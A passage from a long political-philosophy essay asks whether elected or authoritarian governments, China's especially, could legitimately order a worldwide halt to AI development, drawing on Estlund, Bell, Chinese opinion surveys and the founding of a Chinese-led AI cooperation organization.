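Even if the promotion studies had found that China's leaders were the ablest people in the country, the American philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that this would not entitle them to rule. The case for rule by the wise rests on three claims: political questions have better and worse answers, some people know the answers better than others, and their knowledge gives them authority over everyone else. Estlund is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third, replying to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat, but has no right to force the patient to follow that diet.

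Estlund thinks power over people must be justified in a way that nobody with a reasonable point of view would reject. People can reasonably disagree about who is wise, and any test of wisdom may favour a group with shared blind spots that nobody has noticed. If nearly everyone who passes China's tests for high office is a Han Chinese man, the leadership may misunderstand how its policies affect women or Uyghurs, however intelligent its members are.

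Meritocrats can ask what makes the majority boss, since outvoted citizens also have to obey people they disagree with. Estlund answers that an equal vote does not require anyone to accept that somebody else is wiser, and that democratic decisions made after public discussion tend to be better than random ones. Jason Brennan, another American philosopher, objects in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to live under incompetent decisions, just as a defendant has a right not to go to prison because a jury ignored the evidence. That is a good reason to take power away from incompetent people, but it does not settle which competent people should have it, much as a jury's incompetence does not entitle a brilliant lawyer in the public gallery to decide the case.

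Bell's argument is stronger if he drops the claim that knowledge alone gives leaders authority. He says most Chinese people share the ideal of rule by able leaders. If so, the leaders' authority would come partly from that shared belief, and they could answer Estlund's question by pointing to the public. Citizens who reject the ideal would still have a complaint, but every system has citizens who reject it. Meritocrats could also draw on Joseph Raz's view that authority can come from helping people do what they already have reason to do. Bell's reply, at least, depends on whether the public actually agrees.

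### Who owns the state?

Some critics think rule by the able denies popular sovereignty, the principle that political power belongs to the people. Jia Peitao, one of the commentators Bell answered in 2017, argues that the right to vote may be an essential part of a good life for people who govern themselves. Bell replies that, according to surveys, most Chinese people care more about how well a government performs than about how it came to power. Luigi Caranti, an Italian philosopher, argues that politics involves choosing goals as well as finding ways to reach them, and Bell agrees, at least for peaceful and prosperous societies.

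Engineers may be able to estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster, but they have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking for new medicines or higher incomes. A decision to approve the halt would involve both questions. A leader who has passed every examination can claim to be better than other citizens at estimating the risk, but has no obvious advantage in judging how much of it is worth taking.

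Popular sovereignty is part of China's own official doctrine. Article 2 of its constitution says that all power belongs to the people, and the Party describes the people as masters of the country. Bell suggested that the Party rename itself the Chinese Meritocratic Union, but so far it still claims to speak for the people.

Bai offers a compromise on Abraham Lincoln's ideal of government of, by and for the people. He accepts that the state belongs to the people and must serve them, but thinks they need not make all its decisions. This is reasonable up to a point, since a company's owners can leave daily business to managers. But owners who can never dismiss the managers or call a meeting don't control the company in any useful sense. Chinese citizens are in roughly that position with their national leaders, though Bai's scheme would give them more control.

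### What Chinese people tell pollsters

If able leaders get their authority from the public's agreement, the next question is what evidence there is that the public agrees. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports the longest series of independent surveys in China, from Harvard University's Ash Center. A Chinese polling company interviewed more than 31,000 people face to face, in cities and in the countryside, in eight rounds between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86% to 93%, and satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level in the survey, rose from 44% to 70%.

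These numbers probably reflect real improvements. Satisfaction grew most among poorer people and in inland regions, which had gained from new spending on health care, welfare and roads. People also criticized local officials, which suggests they were not simply giving the safest answer to every question. The political scientist Wenfang Tang argued in *Populist Authoritarianism* (2016) that most of the support expressed in Chinese surveys is sincere.

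Meritocratic selection may itself win support. Liu, in *Meritocracy as Authoritarian Co-Optation*, argues that China's civil service examination gives many ordinary graduates a chance to move up, which attaches them to the regime without redistributing income. This works only while people believe that the selection is open and follows rules. The support is real, but it is for a fair chance at a good job, and it doesn't show that the graduates would approve of everything their rulers decide.

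### Answers that people can hide

A villager may feel free to complain about a township clerk and still be afraid to criticize Xi. Researchers use list experiments to find out how many people hide their views. They randomly split respondents into two groups. One sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so the interviewer can't tell which ones. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% of people support the Party.

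In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) put four such lists into an online survey in China, each covering a common measure of support for the regime. On every measure, support was between 24.5 and 26.5 percentage points lower when people could hide their answers. The gap was largest among women and among wealthier, urban and younger people.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran two more online experiments for *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* When asked directly, more than 90% of people said they supported the Party, but support was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. The researchers regard even this range as an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list to hide their answers. The results also suggest that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the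 government.

List experiments are imprecise, and with a thousand people in each group the result can easily be seven or eight points too high or too low. People also tend to undercount when a list is longer, which makes support look lower than it is. And online samples contain more young city-dwellers than the Ash Center's did, so nobody can simply subtract 25 points from its figures. But imprecision alone can't explain a gap that large. A majority probably supports the Party, though a much smaller one than the direct surveys suggest.

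### Approval under censorship

Even 60% approval, which would be high for an elected government, is not the same as consent. Many elected governments are unpopular for most of their time in office, but they keep the right to govern until the next election because voters gave them the job and can take it away. People may like what an unelected government does without ever having authorized it to act for them.

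Censorship weakens the evidence further, because people can't object to things they have never heard of. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave students at Beijing universities free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Access alone changed very little, since almost none of them used it to read foreign news. But the researchers also paid some students to take quizzes on foreign news reports for a few months. Those students kept reading such news after the payments stopped and came to trust the Chinese government less.

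The experiment suggests that the students' earlier trust was sincere, since they could have looked for other news and were not interested. But their lack of interest may itself have come from growing up with censored media and not knowing what they were missing. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification does not count in its favour if the power being justified produced that acceptance. By this standard, a government that controls schools and newspapers can't rely much on the opinions of people who learned about it from them.

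Approval means more when people have heard the case against their government and still support it. Every government influences what its citizens believe, and wealthy owners influence the news in democracies. If any influence were enough to discount approval, no government could claim to have it. But an American who distrusts one newspaper can read another that attacks it, while a Chinese editor who published a serious attack on Xi would lose their job and perhaps go to prison. Some Chinese approval would surely remain if people could hear such criticism, because they know from their own lives that they have become richer, though nobody knows how much.

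### A vote on the whole system

Bell agrees with his critics that carefully controlled polls will not settle doubts about the system. He proposes a referendum in which the Chinese people would vote on a more open form of meritocracy, with greater freedom of speech and association but no elections for the top leaders and no parties that challenge Communist rule. If they voted yes, the system would continue for perhaps 50 years before another vote. Bell hopes that a clear win would make the leaders confident enough to relax their control over society.

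Caranti called Bell's version of the referendum "grotesque" because it did not say what would happen if people voted no. Bell accepts that the ballot might have to name electoral democracy as the alternative. Caranti doubts that the Party would allow such a question. The Party has good reason to refuse, since Pinochet lost a vote of this kind in 1988.

Britain's vote to leave the European Union in 2016 gave Bell another reason to doubt the idea. He had lived in Quebec during its referendums on independence in 1980 and 1995, and had thought the debates there were deeper than those before ordinary elections. He now suggests that voters might first have to pass a simple multiple-choice test on the alternatives, written by independent experts. But a test would exclude some of the people whose consent the referendum was supposed to obtain. It would also raise Estlund's objection again, because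 someone would have to decide who knew enough to vote.

The length of the mandate is also a problem, because a child born the day after the vote would be 50 at the next one. Other constitutions also bind people who never voted on them, but most democracies let each generation amend the constitution and choose new leaders. A shorter period, such as ten years, would make the consent more meaningful but reduce the security that Bell thinks future leaders need during their training.

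Even so, a free and honest referendum would give China's government a better domestic mandate than it has now, partly because citizens would hear the case against the system before deciding whether to keep it.

### How much of a mandate this gives

China's leaders have part of a domestic mandate. Their record gives citizens good reasons to cooperate with much of what they do, such as building railways and running hospitals, and a majority probably supports them even in surveys that let people hide their answers. It would be wrong to treat them like an occupying army. But ability at best qualifies leaders for office, and approval that people can't safely withhold is weak evidence that the public has granted them office.

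Whatever mandate the government has also depends on continued good results, so it suits decisions that later leaders can reverse. If a new pension rule works badly, people complain and the government may change it. The halt would be different because it would commit 1.4 billion people to a future without certain technologies and perhaps to a conflict with other nuclear powers. The promotion system did not test the leaders' judgement on anything like this, and the people who told the Ash Center's interviewers they were satisfied were not thinking about such a decision.

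## Does an elected government have a better claim over foreigners?

Voters gave the elected government in the halt case its job and can take it away, so it has a better domestic mandate than the one-party government. It is tempting to think that some of this advantage carries over abroad, and that people in other countries should accept the halt more readily from a democracy than from a dictatorship. The argument against this, which rests on a symmetry between the two governments, is short:

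1. An election authorizes a government to act for the people who can vote in it.
2. People abroad cannot vote in it.
3. Nothing else about being elected gives a government a right to decide for people abroad.
4. An unelected government has no such right either.
5. So toward people abroad, the two governments stand alike.

### Which premise could be false?

The first premise may tie authority too closely to voting. A ten-year-old in Ohio and a German engineer who lives there cannot vote, but both have to obey American law. *Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority*, a philosophy paper on who may wage war, argues that a government has the authority to fight on a community's behalf because it competently administers justice for the members, whether or not they authorized it.

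This does not support the elected government's claim over people in Nairobi, where its courts and police administer nothing. The paper also holds that questions of authority arise within communities, not between them. When the United States defended South Korea against the North, each government decided for its own people. South Korea's consent lifted the rule that would otherwise have kept American troops out, but it gave South Korea no authority over the Americans.

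Someone could attack the second premise by giving foreigners a say. The best-known proposal of this kind in international law is Benvenisti's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). If all individuals have equal moral worth, a government that acts for some of them has to justify leaving out the rest. According to a comment in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti concludes that states must take foreigners' interests seriously even when no treaty requires it.

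The idea has gained some ground since then. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change, when discussing what people today owe to future generations. In *Trustees of Humanity* (2026), Benvenisti argues that the opinion supports his theory in several important respects. But empires once used the language of trusteeship to justify ruling conquered peoples, according to a page from Tel Aviv University. Benvenisti answered this worry in the *AJIL Symposium*, writing that his version does not justify intervention and instead "invites the foreigner to have voice". A trustee in this sense owes foreigners a hearing but gains no right to decide for them. The duty applies to every state, elected or not, so it doesn't give elected governments a better claim over foreigners.

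Defenders of democracy have a stronger case against the third premise, since elections usually come with courts, newspapers and habits of debate that might protect people abroad. Bell's view of voters counts against the fourth premise, because rulers who don't need votes might be freer to look after outsiders.

### What people abroad gain from another country's democracy

In June 2013 British and American newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had copied from the US National Security Agency. People around the world learned how much of their communication American spies collected, and several governments complained. The US government charged Snowden with espionage, but the following January President Barack Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to apply some privacy safeguards to people of every nationality. Foreigners had no vote, but they gained some protection because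 journalists could print the documents and people abroad could read them and object.

Courts sometimes help too, though slowly. During the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s, British colonial officials in Kenya tortured detainees, who had no vote in British elections. In 2012 a London judge allowed three survivors to sue, and in 2013 the government expressed regret and agreed to pay £19.9 million to settle the claims of 5,228 Kenyans. The engineer in Nairobi might do worse in an American court. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that the parents of a Mexican teenager could not sue the border agent who had shot him from the American side.

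Voters can also remove a government that harms people abroad, but they don't always do so. In March 2004 Spaniards voted out the party that had supported the invasion of Iraq, and the new prime minister withdrew Spain's troops. Spaniards also had reasons of their own, since bombs on Madrid trains had killed more than 190 people three days before the vote. That November Americans re-elected George W. Bush, who had ordered the invasion.

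Rawls wanted citizens to do more than this. Ideally, they would ask themselves what foreign policy they would support if they held office, and reject candidates who break the principles that peoples share. He made this a moral duty and not a legal one, because a legal duty would restrict free speech. *Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (2013), an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, makes a more bureaucratic suggestion. American agencies already have to study the environmental effects of many federal decisions, and they could study the effects on foreigners in a similar way. The article says this at first seemed unlikely in the United States.

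These protections depend on people finding out in time. If the president approves the halt in a secret finding, journalists can't investigate it and judges can't delay it. The elected government would then share most of the one-party government's weaknesses until the halt was over, and by then there might be little left to protect.

### The democratic peace

Rawls also thought that democracies are safer neighbours. His hypothesis, known as the democratic peace, is that as liberal democracies meet certain conditions more fully, peace among them becomes more secure. They also become less likely to fight non-liberal states, except to defend themselves or their allies or to stop severe violations of human rights.

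There are five conditions:

- fair equality of opportunity, especially in education
- a decent distribution of income and wealth
- work for everyone who needs it, with the government as a last resort
- basic health care for all
- public financing of elections, with good public information about policy

A people that meets these conditions has little reason to go to war. It can buy what it lacks for less than conquest would cost, it has no state religion to spread, and its self-respect doesn't depend on ruling anyone else.

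Rawls's main evidence is that firmly established liberal societies have not fought one another since 1800. The record is impressive, though few such societies existed for much of that time. The studies he relied on generally counted a country as democratic if it had regular elections with opposition parties, a parliament with real power, and at least 10% of adults taking part. Rawls's own definition is far stricter, so it leaves fewer cases.

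Rawls acknowledged exceptions. Besides the American covert operations, liberal democracies have often fought undemocratic states, and countries that are now democracies built empires. He attributed these cases to weaknesses in the democracies themselves. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because every real democracy falls short of at least one of the five conditions.

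In the case of the halt, the first part of the hypothesis would reassure only people in settled liberal democracies, so it would not reassure a programmer in Shanghai. Belief in the democratic peace can also be dangerous to outsiders. As *Beyond Democracy Promotion* recounts, some supporters of the Iraq War appealed to Immanuel Kant, whose work inspired the idea of a democratic peace. On the article's reading, Rawls opposed attempts to spread democracy by force.

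### Who may authorize force?

Philosophers who write about war have studied a similar problem, because a war can have a good cause but be fought by the wrong party. In *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, Parry (2017) describes a case in which Angela attacks Vicky and Rachel could stop her, but Vicky competently refuses Rachel's help. Angela deserves to be stopped, yet it seems wrong for Rachel to step in. There is a justification for defending Vicky, but Rachel lacks the standing to act on it.

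It is much harder to tell who has consented in a large group. Parry gives the example of a vote on capping footballers' pay. Fans of the richest clubs would probably reject the cap, fans of all clubs together might approve it, and the whole British public might reject it again. The result depends on who gets to vote, and majority rule can't settle that. In a war, the possible voters include the victims, the bystanders who might suffer, and the citizens who pay for it. The voters in an American election are mainly the people who would pay for the halt.

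In *Authorization and The Morality of War*, Lazar argues that democracies have an advantage that can make the difference between a justified war and an unjustified one. A war is proportionate only if it does enough good to justify the harm. A government that fights without its people's authorization wrongs them, and this counts against the war. With their authorization, it can also act on some of their reasons for fighting. Some wars would therefore be proportionate if a democracy fought them but disproportionate if a dictatorship did.

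If Lazar is right, an elected government might be justified in harming foreigners in a case where an authoritarian government would not be justified in doing the same harm. But the elected government's extra reasons come only from its own people. American voters can let their president act on their interests, but not on the interests of Kenyans.

An elected government's advantage also shrinks in the case of the halt. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war, Lazar's main example of a reason that requires authorization is a people's interest in governing itself. The halt would mainly be meant to save lives, and a government hardly needs a vote to count that as a reason. Lazar also accepts that a state that is not legitimate overall might have its people's authorization for a war of national defence. Most Chinese people might well want protection from a system that could kill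 them, even if nobody had asked them in an election.

James Pattison, a British political theorist, gives foreigners' opinions a more direct role. In *Humanitarian intervention and the responsibility to protect* (2010), he asks who should step in when a government is massacring people. He cares most about whether the intervention will work, but he also thinks an intervener has a better claim if it reflects the views of its own citizens, who provide the money and soldiers, and of people in the country it enters, who bear the risks. He thinks the rest of the world's opinion hardly matters, because most interventions barely affect anyone else.

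The halt would affect everyone, so people outside the approving country would also bear the risks. An election would help meet the requirement for the small part of humanity that lives in that country, but not for everyone else. Governments could instead use surveys to find out what foreigners want. When the Red Cross surveyed people in war-affected countries around 2000, 66% wanted more outside intervention in humanitarian crises and 17% wanted less. An elected government and a one-party government could hire the same pollsters to ask about the halt in dozens of countries.

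### Preventive force and accountability

The halt resembles what lawyers call preventive force, military action against a harm that is neither happening nor about to happen. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that states should use it only under rules that hold them accountable for their claims. They were writing soon after the United States invaded Iraq and failed to find the weapons that were its main reason for invading.

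Under their proposal, a state that wanted to act would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the UN Security Council. After the action, an impartial body would check whether the evidence had been accurate and the force proportionate. If the action proved unjustified, the state would face penalties. Because a powerful state might refuse to pay, it could deposit the money in advance. States that had blocked a justified action would also have to answer for it.

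If the Security Council said no, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. Buchanan and Keohane thus gave elected governments a special role as joint judges, but did not leave each free to act alone. The procedure would suit the halt in some ways, since experts could examine the laboratory's evidence beforehand. The penalties would suit it less well, because money could compensate a company for a lost year but could not easily restore a technology that the halt had ended for good.

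Buchanan and Keohane later became more doubtful about the coalition. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they still think democracies have advantages in deciding whether to use force, including free media, organized activists and good access to information. But the same institutions make leaders answer to their own citizens "not to foreigners", so leaders may underestimate the harm an intervention does to people abroad. China and Russia would probably see the coalition as an alliance against them, and cooperation on trade or climate change might suffer.

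They preferred contracts that a democracy makes before a crisis. The democracy would choose a group of other democracies and authorize them to enter its territory if, for example, its army overthrew the elected government. It could cancel the contract at any time. States could make similar contracts about AI. Kenya might agree that certain partners may shut down a dangerous system in Nairobi if independent experts confirm the danger. The partners' right to act would come from Kenya's consent, and their own elections would matter mainly as a reason for Kenya to trust them.

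### What voters reward

Bell argues that elections neglect foreigners and future generations, a problem he calls the tyranny of the voting community. Politicians need votes, so when voters' interests seriously conflict with those of people who can't vote, the voters' interests tend to win. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his examples in *The China Model* are climate change and the torture of suspected terrorists.

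There is much truth in this. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, its pilots mostly flew above 15,000 feet to avoid ground fire. No allied pilot died in combat, but Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths. Flying that high probably made some mistakes more likely, and leaders who worried about voters at home had good reason to accept that risk.

Voters also seem to give little weight to their own future. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about 15 dollars in later damage. A government that spent heavily to make AI safe for people born in 2080 could likewise expect little reward from voters.

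Colonial history also shows that elections can protect a country's voters while doing very little for the foreigners it rules. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. But up to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when a British government that answered to voters in Britain ruled India.

Bell's point about size, which he also makes in an essay for China-US Focus, does not settle the question. A large country's mistakes do more harm abroad, but that doesn't make its leaders care more about the people who suffer from them. *Meritocracy with Chinese Characteristics*, a review in The New Rambler, objects that Bell uses the United States as his model of what is wrong with democracy. Norwegian voters keep electing governments that give about 1% of national income in foreign aid, among the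 highest shares in the world.

Bell also needs to show that rulers treat foreigners better when they don't answer to voters. Chinese leaders still have to keep the Party, the army and much of the public content, and hardly any foreigners belong to those groups. A ruler who doesn't answer to voters can be more generous to foreigners, but can also be more selfish.

### Do unelected rulers treat outsiders better?

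Aid offers some evidence of how governments treat foreigners, because governments choose how much to give and to whom. In *Rogue Aid?*, Axel Dreher and Andreas Fuchs compared China's aid between 1956 and 2006 with that of other donors. Politics influenced where China sent its aid, but not much more than it influenced other donors, and the researchers found no sign that China mainly favoured countries with natural resources. Elected governments also give for selfish reasons. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59% when that country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

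A later study by Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues was less favourable to China. They located 1,650 Chinese projects in Africa and found that national leaders' birth regions received much more Chinese money while those leaders were in power. World Bank projects showed no such pattern. Elected governments hold most of the votes at the World Bank, but it is a large international bureaucracy, so the difference may be due more to its rules than to democracy.

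In a study of 185 countries between 1990 and 2004, Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer found that democracies made stronger political commitments to limiting climate change, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. The United States has since left the Paris climate agreement twice. China has stayed in it, but emits more carbon dioxide than the United States and the European Union together. Bell is right that voters have neglected outsiders on climate, but unelected governments have not clearly treated them better.

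The Covid pandemic showed a larger difference in openness. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, and Chinese officials held back the virus's genome for more than a week after government laboratories had decoded it. When South African scientists found the Omicron variant in November 2021, they announced it within days. Elected governments in Europe and North America responded by banning most travellers from southern Africa.

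The early record on sharing COVID-19 vaccines counts against the democracies. India's elected government stopped most exports in the spring of 2021 when infections rose at home, and the United States kept most of its early doses. China sold more than a billion doses abroad that year, which was easier because it had very few infections of its own. The United States later donated more doses than any other country.

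The view that democracies are gentler with outsiders is weakest in war. The political scientist Alexander Downes studied wars between states and found that democracies were at least as likely as other governments to attack civilians deliberately, particularly in long wars they were desperate to win. He thought public pressure to save the country's own soldiers was part of the reason. A government that believed a rival's AI might kill its citizens would face similar pressure.

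These comparisons are imperfect, because democracies are richer on average and China is only one authoritarian state. They give little support to the claim that rulers without voters take better care of foreigners, and only modest support to the claim that elected governments do. The evidence is stronger on openness, where the elected governments usually did better.

### Three conclusions about the halt

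Someone who denies the third premise outright would conclude that democracy gives a government standing over foreigners. The elected government could then order the halt by right, even if the decision was foolish, while the consultative and one-party governments could not. Like a right based on control, this view grants far too much, because the elected governments of India and America could each claim to decide for the other's citizens.

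A more modest conclusion is that democracy gives a government no authority over foreigners but makes abuse less likely. None of the three governments would have the right to order the halt. But people abroad would have more reason to believe the elected government's evidence if reporters, judges and opposition politicians had been free to challenge it. They would also have a better chance of learning afterwards whether the danger had been real.

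The last possibility is that it makes no difference to people abroad whether a government is elected or authoritarian. They would then judge the halt only by its effects and the evidence for it.

| Conclusion | Elected government | Consultative government | One-party government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy confers external standing | May order the halt | May not | May not |
| Democracy only makes abuse less likely | No right to order it, but more trust if it acts openly | No right; some trust if outsiders can test its evidence | No right, and little reason for trust |
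| Regime type makes no difference | No right | No right | No right |

The modest view fits the evidence best. Elected governments' record on aid, emissions and war is a reason not to trust them very far, but outsiders learn more from them than from authoritarian governments, and that information matters a great deal when one government says everyone is in danger.

A government gets that advantage by deciding openly, not by being elected. If an American president approved the halt in secret, people abroad would have little more reason to trust the decision than if the Politburo had approved it. A consultative government that published its evidence and let foreign scientists question its engineers might deserve more trust than either. None of these governments would gain the right to close a laboratory in Nairobi this way, but one that had shown Kenya its evidence would be much more likely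 to get Kenya's consent.

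## On what grounds could the Chinese state claim to act for humanity on AI?

If winning an election gives a government no right to decide for foreigners, the lack of elections does not by itself make China's claim to decide for them weaker than that of the United States. Both governments need some other basis for that claim. No Chinese leader has claimed a right to halt the world's AI development. But Chinese officials and philosophers have argued at length that China should help shape the world's rules, and a defender of the halt could draw on their arguments.

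### A permanent seat on the Security Council

The UN Charter comes closer than any other treaty to letting someone act for humanity. In Article 24, member states agree that the Security Council acts on their behalf when it deals with threats to peace, and in Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. The Council used this power in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could conceivably declare that runaway AI development threatens peace and order every state to stop it.

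China is one of the Council's five permanent members, but the states gave this power to the Council as a whole. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. China can therefore block a halt that others want, but it cannot order one alone. Sovereignty doesn't give China that authority either, because it protects Kenya's right to decide for itself as much as China's.

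### The size of China's population

China has about 17% of the world's people, and it seems fair that a government responsible for so many should have more influence than Iceland's. Some joint institutions give more populous countries more influence. Most European Union laws need the support of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's.

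But Germany's extra weight comes from rules that Malta accepted, and the other members can still outvote Germany. Population is a good reason to give a country more weight within a shared procedure, but it doesn't entitle the country to act without one. The argument also works only if the Communist Party speaks for 1.4 billion people, who have never had a safe way to reject it.

### A community with a shared future

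Since 2013 Xi Jinping has promoted the idea of "a community with a shared future for mankind", meaning that countries now depend on each other so much that none can be safe or prosperous alone. The Party added the phrase to its own constitution in 2017 and to the state constitution in 2018.

The government applied this to AI in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. In the version that China (2025) submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, the government describes AI governance as a task that all countries share and that affects the fate of all humanity. This is a good answer to any government that calls its AI laboratories a purely domestic matter. If an accident in one country could kill people in every country, everyone has a legitimate interest in preventing it.

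But everyone has reason to take part in a decision that affects everyone, and being affected doesn't entitle any one country to decide for the rest. The initiative calls for consensus through dialogue and cooperation. It also holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. A Chinese laboratory that carried out the halt would be using AI to end other countries' development of AI.

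### Zhao Tingyang's "all under heaven"

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, offers a more ambitious theory in *The Tianxia System* (2005) and *All under Heaven* ("tianxia" means "all under heaven"). Zhao complains that modern politics treats the nation state as the largest political unit. Even at the UN, he argues, governments bargain for their own countries and nobody looks after the world as a whole. He would treat the world as a single political community with no outside, where nobody is a foreigner.

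Zhao's model is the Zhou dynasty, which overthrew the Shang around 1046 BCE. The Zhou were too few to rule the region's many other peoples by force. In his account, they built a network of states that kept their own lands and customs and had more to gain from belonging than from rebelling. He wants arrangements in which one member cannot gain unless the others gain too. This is stricter than the usual test in economics, Pareto improvement, which requires only that somebody gains and nobody loses.

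The theory gives more weight to the interests of the engineer in Nairobi than most Western accounts of foreign policy do, because she would count as a member of the community the decision had to serve. It also fits the danger from AI well, since a government that looks after only its own citizens has too little reason to protect everyone else.

William Callahan, a scholar of international relations, objected in 2008 that Zhao's system might replace Western dominance with Chinese dominance. If the system has no outside, people who don't want to belong have nowhere to go. Zhao thinks a ruler needs the support of the people, but he has argued that careful observation is a better guide to what people want than elections, which money and the media distort. A government that measured its support this way could easily conclude that the whole world supported it.

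Zhao answers the charge of dominance by saying that a future tianxia would belong to the world and not to China. That is a fair reply, but it means the theory is no longer useful to the present Chinese government. The halt would then need approval from a world institution that does not exist.

### Bai and Mencius on who may intervene

Bai, who wants a legislature with one elected house, defends inequality between states more openly. In *Against Political Equality* he proposes a "new tian xia model", based on the Confucian ideal that people should care about everyone in the world, but more about those close to them. On this view, a Chinese government could put Chinese people first as long as it didn't ignore everyone else.

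Bai's principle for war and other interventions is that "humane responsibility overrides sovereignty". In his theory, a powerful and humane state has a duty to protect people elsewhere, and a foreign ruler's sovereignty does not always rule this out. He compares the principle with the Responsibility to Protect, a doctrine UN members endorsed in 2005, under which they may act through the Security Council when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Of all the Chinese arguments, Bai's most strongly supports acting abroad without the other government's consent.

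It also sets a demanding test. Bai takes the theory from Mencius, who lived through a real case. Around 314 BCE the state of Qi invaded its neighbour Yan, which had fallen into civil war after its king gave his throne to a minister. Before the invasion, an official asked Mencius whether it would be right to attack Yan, and he said yes. He later explained that nobody had asked him who had the right to attack. If asked, he would have said that only an agent of Heaven did, just as a murderer may deserve to die but only the judge may have him executed.

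Mencius distinguished whether an act is permissible from whether a particular actor has standing to do it. He judged an invader's standing by how the invaded people responded. The people of Yan first met Qi's army with food and drink, because they hoped it would rescue them. When the army killed and looted, Mencius told Qi's king to release his prisoners, consult the people of Yan about a new ruler, and leave.

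By this test a state must be humane, and the people it claims to help must welcome it. The UN's findings on Xinjiang are strong evidence that the Chinese government is not humane, and a surprise halt would give people in Nairobi no chance to welcome or reject it beforehand. Bai devotes part of his book to problems with Mencius's theory. One obvious problem is that a powerful state can always call itself humane, as the king of Qi presumably believed he was.

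### How China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization

Support from other governments would be better evidence than any of these theories, and China has been seeking it. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as a response to the "Global South", a loose name for developing countries. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had formally announced it would join until the signing a year later.

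On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. The other founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed the next day, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify.

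*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists the first 37 countries to support WAICO. It repeats a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's territory and population. According to UN population figures, they have about 40% of the world's people, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Mexico are not on the list, so support is far from complete even among developing countries.

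The agreement gives WAICO four aims: to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand cooperation in a fair and open environment, to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and to deal with AI's risks together. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the main rules:

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
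| Decisions | The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| Quorum | Two-thirds of all members |
| Start | The agreement takes effect after three ratifications |
| Money | Members pay according to their class in the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept contributions from companies, individuals and others |
| Leaving | A member must give at least a year's written notice |

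Under these rules, each country has one vote regardless of population, so China's vote would count the same as that of Dominica, which has about 66,000 inhabitants. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and as few as 18 could then pass a decision, whether or not China was among them.

However, the agreement takes effect with only three members, and two of them would then be a quorum. Magliveras warns that this could turn a world organization into a bilateral arrangement. China could hardly present a decision it took with one other country as the will of the developing world.

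### What the members delegated to China

WAICO's functions are modest. It is meant to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source software, and support the UN's work on AI. Magliveras describes no power to inspect a laboratory, license a model or order anyone to stop. Any authority the members delegate goes to the Council, where China can be outvoted.

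Most of them have not yet delegated even that much. A country that signs a treaty must avoid defeating its purpose, but the treaty's terms don't bind it until it ratifies. When China ratified on 6 November, the agreement still needed two more ratifications to take effect. Cao and Sun reported that the Foreign Ministry promised to get the organization running and to focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

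*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the organization's purpose as the healthy development of AI "for the benefit of all humanity". A government can act for people's benefit without representing them, as it does when it sends food to a famine. The halt requires representation as well as benefit, because it takes a decision away from other people.

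China does gain influence as WAICO's host and founder and as a major supplier of technology. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, presents the views of three experts. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organization, thinks China will use WAICO to spread a model of governance that defers to state control of information. Veronika Blablová thinks WAICO mostly brings together things China was already doing with individual countries, but expects it to build a lasting group of supporters for China's positions at the UN.

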